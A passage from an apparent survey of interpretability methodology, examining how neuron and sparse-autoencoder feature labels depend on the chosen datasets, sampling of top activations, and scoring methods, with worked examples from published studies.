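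Others dispute his new reading. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, cites Chris Potts's view that the essay is little more than a hunch. It also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

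### Disclosing how often a method works

Researchers can answer part of Casper's criticism by reporting their failures as well as their successes. The best-known example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model out of 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to the output and how they influenced one another. They then tested hypotheses from the graphs by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

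The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They state that the paper's case studies are all successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They did not formally preregister hypotheses, but they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

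The figure of a quarter is useful but imprecise. Lindsey and colleagues say it was difficult to quantify, and whether an insight is satisfying is a matter of judgement. The figure also covers only the prompts they tried, which were not a random sample of what people ask Claude.

Readers need to know how often a method succeeds to judge how much they can infer from its successes. Suppose a researcher draws graphs for 100 prompts, can make sense of 25, and finds two-step reasoning in 20 of those. That is 80% of the graphs the researcher understood, but the true figure for all 100 prompts could be anywhere between 20% and 95%, because any number of the other 75 graphs could also hide two-step reasoning.

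The choice of what to study also matters for safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous mechanism, and that a method would reveal it a quarter of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that if their methods found no problem in a model, that would be only a very modest reason to think it safe.

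### Existence, prevalence and generality

A case study can support three increasingly strong claims, each of which needs a different sample: that a mechanism exists, that it is common, and that it explains a behaviour in general.

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The attribution graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses a two-step mechanism on this prompt.

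To claim that a mechanism is common, a researcher has to specify a set of prompts and draw a random sample from it. About 100 prompts are enough to estimate a percentage to within ten points either way. Lindsey and colleagues come closest to such an estimate in their study of rhyming poems. In their main example, the model activated features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the rhyming line. They had expected it to improvise. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they suggest that the model may not always plan, or that their substitute model may lack features for some of the words, in which case the method missed planning that did occur.

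A mechanism can be common and still not fully explain the behaviour. The Dallas graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. If both paths were active on every prompt about state capitals, two-step reasoning would be present every time but would account for only part of each answer. To claim that a mechanism is general, researchers therefore need to measure how much of the answer it accounts for on each prompt, and to include prompts on which it might fail, such as questions about a city whose name occurs in several states.

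The newest prevalence figures come from Cammarata's preliminary audit of single neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Earlier estimates were far lower. He recalls that an OpenAI project he started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, even by its most generous measure. Models and tools have changed since then, but so have the definitions. Cammarata says the new percentages depend on how weak an activation the auditor counts and on what the auditor regards as one thing.

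An audit like this answers the criticism that researchers show only their best neurons, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they can explain. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are compatible because researchers could find a clear function for nine neurons in ten and still not know how those neurons together produce an answer.

### From one model to others

Most circuit studies examine a single model. Biderman and colleagues note that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they usually don't know whether it exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium, or in a copy of GPT-2 Small trained from different random starting weights. They cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues in which the broad mechanisms stayed consistent across model sizes and stages of training, but the neurons involved changed considerably. A claim about an individual neuron is therefore too specific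 to apply to other models, even if they share the mechanism.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats generalizing from one model to others as a sampling problem. Researchers study one or a few models to draw conclusions about a larger population, which they rarely specify. Trott suggests five ways a component in one model might correspond to a component in another: it might perform the same function, be at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to the same kinds of components, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

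He tested two of these, depth and timing, on attention heads that look back at the previous token. For a sentence of n tokens, he scored each head by

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to token j. A head that always looked at the previous token would score 1. Trott computed the scores at 16 points in the training of 36 small models from the Pythia family, with nine random seeds for each of four sizes.

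In models of every size, strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in the larger ones. Their location varied more. They formed in layer 3 in some of the smallest models and in layer 4 in others, and there was little agreement across sizes. A researcher who had studied one Pythia model could therefore have predicted when such heads would appear in another, but not reliably where. This is a favourable case for generalising between models, because Trott chose a simple component and closely related models. He also measured only which tokens the heads attended to, not how they affected the models' output.

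Studying more models of the same family doesn't fully solve the problem, because companies and laboratories built the available models for their own purposes, and these models aren't a random sample of possible ones. For example, early researchers used InceptionV1 as their standard test case and found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features, on the same data and at the same size, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. If he is right, the field mistook some properties of one old design for properties of neural networks in general.

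His own side of the argument has a similar weakness. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to his essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its blocks of neurons on each token. Keeping the most active 7.8% of the neurons in those blocks and setting the rest to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of their neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 21.5% and the smallest needed 37.9%, though the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons on each token.

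## The same unit gets different labels from different datasets

After choosing a unit, a researcher searches a probing dataset for inputs that activate it. In 2021, researchers at Google reported that the choice of dataset can determine what the unit seems to mean. They read the top-activating examples for neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. A neuron's examples would suggest a clear theme in one dataset and an equally clear but unrelated theme in the next.

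### Neuron 221

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) begins with neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". A researcher who saw only these questions might have labelled the neuron "song titles". Among 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top examples began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top examples described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

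To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added 203,736 sentences from a random sample of Wikipedia, for a total of 624,712 sentences in four datasets. BERT puts a marker at the start of each sentence, and they represented each sentence by the activations of the final layer's 768 neurons at this marker. They picked random neurons and random directions, each direction being a weighted sum of all 768 activations with random weights. For each neuron or direction, they took the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most strongly. For comparison, they also made sets of ten random sentences.

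Two people read each set and noted any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared. They knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both readers saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of the 33 sets for random directions (82%) and 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences (14%). Patterns in the neuron sets covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences, compared with 5.1 in the sets of random sentences. The readers were therefore mostly seeing real patterns. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, even after the researchers merged descriptions that meant the same thing.

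Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Szegedy and colleagues similarly found in 2014 that arbitrary directions often seem meaningful.

The 14% figure may also understate how easily people see patterns in random sentences, because two readers had to agree, and a researcher who labels units alone doesn't have that check. In another 38% of the random sets, only one of the two readers saw a pattern. If each reading counts separately, people saw a pattern in 19 of 58 readings, or about a third.

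### Why the theme changes

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language. They trained a simple linear classifier on BERT's 768 numbers, and it identified which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy. The top ten sentences from two corpora therefore come from different regions of activation space.

Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences that lie furthest along a direction are often close neighbours, so they tend to share a topic whatever the direction represents. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are Alpine and mostly German-speaking, while the northernmost towns in Japan include snowy fishing ports. Someone who saw only the Italian list might conclude that "north" meant "Alpine".

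The third cause is error by the readers. One of the six recorded 1.6 patterns per neuron or direction, while another recorded 0.56.

To test the second cause, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar the top ten sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. If the theme comes from a neighbourhood, the two sets of similarities should look alike. They sorted each set into bins and calculated a locality score

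L = [min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂) + …] / [max(a₁, b₁) + max(a₂, b₂) + …]

where a₁ is the number of similarities in the first bin for one set and b₁ is the number for the other. If the counts are 4, 6, 0 and 0, 6, 4, then L = 6/14, or about 0.43. Identical counts give 1.

The average score was 0.026 where readers had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). Within individual corpora, the difference was significant at the 5% level for Quora and the novels, but not for either set of Wikipedia text. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns arise mainly from neighbourhoods. Both averages are close to zero, however, so the scores support only the weaker conclusion that neighbourhoods contribute.

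A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. In the Quora data, the 1% of questions that were most unlike the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. One question, about a word in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 neurons. A researcher reading one neuron at a time could have found song lyrics in dozens of them without noticing that it was the same question each time. These sentences don't explain the whole effect, because the themes still changed between corpora after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

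It is safer to read the top examples from each corpus separately and see whether the labels agree than to merge the corpora and take the top ten overall. Merging can hide disagreement between the corpora. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the weakest of the top ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than the strongest sentence from the other. The merged top ten would then all come from one corpus, and the researcher would see a single consistent theme.

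Reading only the top of the list causes errors even with a good dataset. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates on pets. Both "pet" and "animal" fit every picture that activates it, so showing that "animal" is too broad requires pictures of animals that don't activate it, such as bears or monkeys. A label can also be too narrow, when a unit responds to several things and the label names only one. The top examples from different corpora may then show different things the unit responds to, and conflicting labels may all be partly right. Neuron 221 may be such a unit, though nobody has shown what its three themes have in common.

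### Concepts that hold in one dataset or in all of them

A neuron whose theme depends on the corpus might still represent something that holds everywhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more common along a particular direction, wherever one starts. A dataset-level concept also has such a direction, but only within the region that one dataset occupies. Similarly, German becomes more common as one travels north in Italy, but not in Japan. A local concept appears as a cluster of similar sentences, but doesn't become steadily more common in any direction.

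They looked for the first two kinds by counting words. They used 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in each corpus. For each neuron, they divided a corpus's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Five groups in random order would show a steady trend 1.7% of the time.

In each of the four corpora, between 22.7% and 29.6% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, far more than chance would produce. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four, so just 6 to 8% of the trends found in any one corpus also appeared in the other three.

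Still, some concepts seem to be global. About 1.6% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in all four corpora, compared with the roughly 0.06% expected if trends in different corpora were independent. The tokens with the most consistent trends were mostly punctuation and common grammatical words, such as the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are", though they also included "god".

The test probably misses some global concepts, especially those that involve rarer words. A token that appears 100 times in a corpus appears only about 20 times in each of the five groups, and chance can easily change that number by four or five. One such change can break a real trend, and a trend must hold in all four corpora to count as global. The result is good evidence that many trends are specific to a dataset, but 1.9% is not a reliable estimate of how much BERT represents in the same way across datasets.

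The reading experiment was also small. Bolukbasi and colleagues say they annotated 25 neurons, but their counts for the four corpora add up to 25, so they seem to have annotated 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons. Only five sets came from Quora, so at most five neurons had readings in all four corpora. The readers knew which corpus each set came from, which may have encouraged them to describe the same theme in different terms. The experiment covered one model and one summary of each sentence. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same effect, but the researchers left a full analysis to others.

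### Concept datasets in vision

Researchers who explain image classifiers often start from a fixed list of concepts. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, uses images in which people have marked objects, materials and other concepts. It labels each unit with the concept whose marked areas best match the areas where the unit activates, so a unit can only receive a label that is in the dataset.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues examined several methods of this type and found that using different datasets could produce very different explanations of the same model. For example, a method might explain a model's "bedroom" prediction by the presence of a bed if the dataset labels beds and lamps. If the dataset labels only people and animals, the method can't refer to beds and may cite the absence of animals instead.

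Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts in these datasets were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. If lamps are harder for a network to learn than bedrooms, the network probably doesn't recognise bedrooms by their lamps.

### Sparse autoencoder features in four corpora

Since 2021, many researchers have moved from neurons to SAE features, partly hoping that each feature has one meaning. A feature with one meaning should get roughly the same label from any dataset that contains enough examples of it. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They studied SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and labelled the same features using each of four corpora: the Pile (the mixed collection the SAEs were trained on), web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. They took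 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each corpus. For each feature, they then gave an explainer, Google's Gemini Flash, up to ten of the passages from that corpus that activated the feature most strongly.

They print the labels for several features, including these three:

| Feature | The Pile | Web pages | Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7223 (Pythia-160M) | Bacteria that cause infections | Diseases, viruses and bacteria | Diseases and medical conditions | Computer viruses |
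| 63699 (Apertus-8B) | Headings and introductions | Physical properties of objects | Who said or believed something | Assembly language |
| 4081 (Apertus-8B) | Titles, headings and summaries | The end of a phrase | Passive constructions with "by" | Comments in assembly language |

The labels for feature 7223 differ, but a broader label such as "viruses and infections" would cover them. For each of the other two features, the labels have no obvious common theme.

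Feature 63699 also shows that a label can score well even if another dataset would have produced a different one. van der Ben and colleagues had a language model predict from each label how strongly the feature would activate on various texts, and compared the predictions with the true activations. On this test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the four labels scored between 0.68 and 0.82. A researcher using any one of the four corpora would have had a plausible label with a respectable score.

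The researchers chose these features as illustrations, so they may not be typical. The averages cover 159 to 267 features per experiment. The next table shows how much the labels and two kinds of score changed when van der Ben and colleagues varied one choice at a time. For the labels, 1 means identical, and lower numbers mean greater differences. For the scores, each percentage is the share of the variation attributed to one of the five choices. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

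| Choice varied | Similarity of labels | Variation in scores for predicting which texts activate the feature | Variation in scores for predicting how strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.84 / 0.82 | 60% / 46% | 38% / 39% |
| Explainer | 0.85 / 0.84 | 11% / 9% | 5% / 5% |
| Random draw of examples from one corpus | 0.89 / 0.88 | 20% / 17% | 50% / 47% |
| Wording of the label | 0.94 / 0.95 | 8% / 13% | 4% / 5% |
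| Design of the SAE | not measured | 1% / 15% | 2% / 3% |

Changing the corpus altered the labels most, though only slightly more than changing the explainer from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o mini. Even unrelated labels can score high on this similarity scale, so a score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean that labels are close in meaning. The four labels for feature 4081, for example, have an average similarity of 0.81.

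The corpus was also the largest source of variation in the first kind of score and the second largest in the other. The design of the SAE mattered much less, although researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs. The percentages are approximate. The table uses those in the paper's appendix, which differ from those in the main text by up to nine points.

The table probably overstates how much the score for predicting strength depends on which examples a researcher happens to pick, because something must have affected all the features in a random draw together. For each draw, the researchers picked ten of the hundred passages that activated a feature most strongly. Averaged over more than 200 features in Pythia-160M, the score should vary by only about 0.02 between draws, but it was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. The same two draws gave 0.46 and −0.13 in Apertus-8B.

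A feature's score can reasonably depend on the corpus. A feature for Python code should be hard to evaluate on Wikipedia, and more than a quarter of the features didn't activate at all in at least one corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but point out that scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and the web pages. Both are general collections, so specialised features probably can't explain the inconsistency.

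In this experiment, each corpus supplied both the examples for the label and the texts for the test. The scores therefore don't show how a label written from Wikipedia would perform on code. To find that out, a researcher has to write the label from one dataset and test it on another.

### Labels that fail on another dataset

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such cases while testing whether SAE features help with classification. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and for each one looked for the feature that best separated the two answers in the language model Gemma 2 9B. They measured separation by the chance that a random "yes" example activates the feature more than a random "no" example, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They then had a language model label the best features.

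One feature had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". In a dataset about countries, however, it separated Italian examples from the rest with a score of 0.989. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the label was wrong and that the feature responds to Italian concepts.

That conclusion also depends on a dataset. The score shows that the feature picks out Italian examples in one collection, but it might respond to something else those examples share, such as the spelling of their names. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a feature labeled "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations" distinguished headlines from Barack Obama's presidency from other headlines with a score of 0.782. They treat the match as spurious, and it would be a poor reason to relabel the feature "Obama's presidency". A second dataset can therefore cast doubt on a label without showing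 what the right label is.

A label can also be correct but leave out a condition. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "living room" that detected it in English text with a score of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature responded most to English and not at all to French. English text alone could not have shown that the label should have been "living rooms, in English".

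This would matter to anyone using the feature as a detector. In eight tests with altered data, including translated texts and unfamiliar kinds of names, classifiers built on SAE features often performed worse than a simple classifier built directly on the model's activations. The activations often still contained the relevant information, but the chosen features no longer captured it.

### The text used to train the autoencoder

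With SAEs, the choice of training dataset also matters, before anyone looks for examples. Kissane and colleagues showed in 2024 that SAEs trained on web-style text can lack a refusal feature that SAEs trained on chats have. A researcher using an SAE that lacks it could search any number of harmful requests for top-activating examples and still not find a refusal feature.

This kind of gap may not show up in label scores. Van der Ben and colleagues cite work by Paulo and colleagues in which the training data had little effect on how well labels scored. That result is compatible with the gap, because a score measures how well a label fits a feature the SAE has, and a missing feature has no label to score.

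Chance also affects which features an SAE learns. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text from different random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). A little over half the features were shared in GPT-2 Small, but only 9 to 11% were in Llama 3.1 8B. So if a feature appears in one SAE but not in another trained on different text, the text may not be the reason. To find out, a researcher needs to train several SAEs on each dataset.

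Cho and colleagues suspected that SAEs become less consistent when their training text is unlike anything the model has learned. To avoid such text, they had each model write the text used to train its SAEs, given only the marker that begins a document. For Pythia-2.8B, SAEs shared 29% of their features when trained on the model's own text, compared with 13 to 22% for three collections of instructions and answers. Text from Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model in the same family, gave 23%. For Pythia-1.4B, the model's own text had almost no advantage over two of the three instruction collections.

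In all five models that Cho and colleagues compared, SAEs trained on the Pile shared more features than SAEs trained on the model's own output. They attribute this to web text being varied enough to cover most of what these models have learned.

Cho and colleagues also counted "fake" features, which activate on more than 10% of random strings of tokens. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had a smaller share of these features. But they didn't check whether individual features were easier to interpret. Consistency alone also doesn't show that a feature is real, because two SAEs can learn the same quirk of their training text.

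*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why a trained SAE can work less well on a new kind of text. A model's activations on any collection of text lie mostly along a limited number of directions, and an SAE learns directions that suit its training text. If activations on the new text lie along other directions, the SAE reproduces them less accurately.

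A simplified case with two dimensions shows the cost. Suppose an SAE can reproduce only one direction, and that on the new text the average squared activation is 9 along the main direction and 1 at right angles to it. If the SAE's direction is at an angle θ to the main one, its average squared error is

error = 1 + (9 − 1) sin²θ

The error is 1 with perfect alignment and 3 at 30 degrees. Lim and colleagues prove more generally that the extra error lies between two multiples of the squared distance between the directions the SAE covers and those the model uses.

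Lim and colleagues address this by turning the SAE's directions towards the ones the model uses on the new text and then refitting them. Each feature still activates on the same inputs, with the same strength. The procedure needs about 2,000 activations and took under three seconds for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. They tried it on recent web text, financial filings and prompts designed to make models invent facts, and it usually did better than retraining on the new text.

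In one example, Lim and colleagues examined three features when GPT-2 Small was about to predict the word "American". With the original directions, the features seemed to favour other words over nationalities (a combined score of −0.55). With the corrected directions, they favoured nationalities (+1.39). A researcher who described these features by their effect on the output would have reached opposite conclusions before and after the correction. This is a single prompt, and Lim and colleagues don't say how often such reversals occur.

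Misaligned directions are only part of the problem. On the prompts designed to make GPT-2 Small invent facts, Lim and colleagues measured how much the model's output depended on the features their method ranked as most important. Turning the directions without refitting them removed the misalignment completely but lowered this measure from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone raised it to 0.85, and doing both raised it to 0.96. Lim and colleagues also caution that a feature's meaning may change when its direction does, even though it activates on exactly the same inputs, so a label written before the correction may need rechecking.

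## Labels written from and scored on the strongest activations

Even within one corpus, the choice of examples affects the label. A unit may activate on thousands of passages, but whoever labels it reads a few dozen at most. The labeller is now usually a language model, because an SAE can have millions of features, and a language model often scores the label too. If the labelling and the scoring both rely on the strongest activations, a mistaken label can still score well.

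### How automated labelling works

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write labels for another model's neurons and then score those labels. They released labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE features. They run a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens and record where each feature activates. For each feature, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it and mark which tokens it fires on and how strongly. They then prompt an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, to find a common pattern in these passages and write a short label. Labelling a million features costs about $200.

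A language model, the scorer, then receives the label and other passages, some of which activate the feature. In a test called detection, it has to pick out the passages that do. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Guessing gets about half the answers right in either test. Simulation, which Bills and colleagues used, is harder because the scorer has to predict the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

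These tests can give the same label very different scores. A label about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because it's easier to recognise a marked web address than to predict which part of it will activate the feature. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation between detection and simulation scores was 0.44.

### Top examples, quantiles and random samples

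Researchers commonly follow Bills and colleagues in showing the explainer a unit's top-activating examples. Bricken and colleagues instead used 49 examples from different parts of the activation range. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the examples on more than 500 features: taking the strongest, drawing equal numbers from each quantile (a band containing an equal share of the activating passages), and sampling at random from all the activating passages. The table gives the median scores. The embedding score comes from a small model that measures how similar each passage is to the label.

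| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Quantiles and random sampling gave similar results, as expected, since 40 random passages will usually be spread across the quantiles. Labels from top examples had slightly worse median scores on two tests and a slightly better one on the third. The medians don't show that these labels were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but worse at recognising passages that activate it weakly.

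One feature responds to "buffer" and similar words. The explainer's label from the top examples described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Its label from examples across the whole range of activations also included zones, cushions, film buffs and Buffy the television character. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one.

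For another feature, the top examples worked better. They were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the label based on them scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range led the explainer to produce a vague label about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, hardly better than chance.

The test also favours labels written from the whole range of activations, because Paulo and colleagues took equal numbers of activating test passages from each of ten quantiles. The research group EleutherAI, which had found a similar pattern in July 2024, pointed out that scores should rise when the examples used for labelling match those used for testing. It also found that weak activations tend to be less related to a feature's main concept. Someone who plans to act only on strong activations may therefore prefer the narrower label, as long as they don't assume it describes everything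 that activates the feature.

### What a short window leaves out

An explainer given 32-token passages can't detect a pattern that depends on text before the passage. Imagine a feature that activates on a character's name only if the character died earlier in the story. The passages would contain forty names and no deaths, so the explainer might label the feature "names of fictional characters". A scorer given equally short passages couldn't detect the mistake.

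Paulo and colleagues expect their method to describe such long-range features poorly. They tried other passage lengths and found that scores hardly changed, but their longest passages may still have been too short for these features. Some features don't activate without enough preceding text. In a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 features, an average of 15% per layer never activated when Paulo and colleagues processed text in blocks of 256 tokens. With blocks of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAE, only 5% stayed inactive.

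In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut passages down to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. Many features then failed to activate on their own examples. Tian and colleagues excluded these features and rare ones, which together made up 79% of the features in SAEs with a million features. Results from short passages may therefore cover only the simpler and more common features.

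### How a score can repeat the selection error

Bills and colleagues scored each neuron's label on ten passages, five containing some of the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Since most neurons and features respond strongly to only a small part of ordinary text, the score mainly measures whether the label fits the strongest activations and doesn't fit text in general.

The hypothetical unit described earlier fires on all 100 legal texts in a dataset of 100,000, and more weakly on all 900 texts with dates. Its five strongest activations are all on legal texts, and there is a 96% chance that none of the five random texts contains a date. A label can be scored by giving each text a 1 if the label covers it and a 0 if not, then correlating these values with the unit's activations. On a typical sample of ten, the label "legal text" has a correlation above 0.99. On the full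 dataset, its correlation is only 0.54, while "legal texts and texts with dates" reaches 0.94.

A label that is too broad can go undetected in the same way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a neuron that activates only on "2000". Suppose its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about 2001. The label will get a perfect score unless one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of a perfect score is 99.5%.

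### The pets neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label as a prediction of which inputs will activate a unit. An input counts as active if the unit's activation on it is high, and as covered if the label fits it. Three common scores are then

recall = (active and covered) / (active)

precision = (active and covered) / (covered)

intersection over union (IoU) = (active and covered) / (active or covered)

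They apply these to their example of the pets neuron, using six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Pictures covered | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The labels "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall. Precision is the same for "pet" and "dog", because the neuron activates on every picture that either label covers. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

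The most common way to check labels for image models is to show people some highly activating pictures and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall.

### Which scores notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests of the scores. Both start with a correct label and a record of which inputs it covers. The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow by dropping each covered input with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test imitates one that is too broad by adding random inputs until the label covers twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

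They tried 18 scores on real units in vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The next table shows how often some of the scores fell for real units.

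| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation on a uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

Most failures occur because units activate rarely. If a unit activates on 100 inputs out of 100,000, a label that covers those inputs and 100 others is correct on 99.9% of all inputs, but its IoU is only 0.5.

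Correlation passes the extra-labels test on a uniform sample but fails it when half the sample consists of top-activating inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the second case with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Extra labels on the top inputs change nothing, since the correct label already covers them. If the extra labels fall on 0.1% of the remaining inputs, the random half has a 2.5% chance of including one. The score then behaves like recall and favours labels that are too broad.

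The missing-labels test may also be too easy for top-and-random sampling. It removes labels at random, so some top inputs lose theirs and the score drops. But an explainer that reads only top examples will tend to write a label that leaves out inputs with weaker activations. That is how "legal text" could score above 0.99. Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and a score could pass them and still miss this error.

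In another comparison, they used units with known functions, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, and measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores almost 0. Correlation scored 0.88 on the full data but 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. They also recommend testing a label on data that weren't used to write it, but a researcher who takes only the strongest activations from the new data may repeat the original mistake.

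### Confident labels that fail

Huang and colleagues tested the labels from Bills and colleagues more thoroughly. They randomly picked 300 of the about 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) whose labels scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted the label.

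On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56, so more than a third of the examples that fitted a label didn't activate the neuron, and half of those that activated it didn't fit the label. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Labels with higher original scores did no better, with a correlation of −0.1 between the two measures. But all 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

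Huang and colleagues' test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, however weak. Bills and colleagues had claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant a label explained most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Many of these labels may be fair descriptions of strong activations, but most users of a label want to know what the neuron does as a whole, and the labels describe that poorly.

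Huang and colleagues also tested, with activation patching, whether the model used the neurons as the labels suggested. If a neuron represents years, patching in its value from a prompt about another year should change the model's answer to "The year after … is". They found little or no evidence of such effects. A concept may be spread across many neurons, in which case changing one would do little even if its label were right.

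### Near misses

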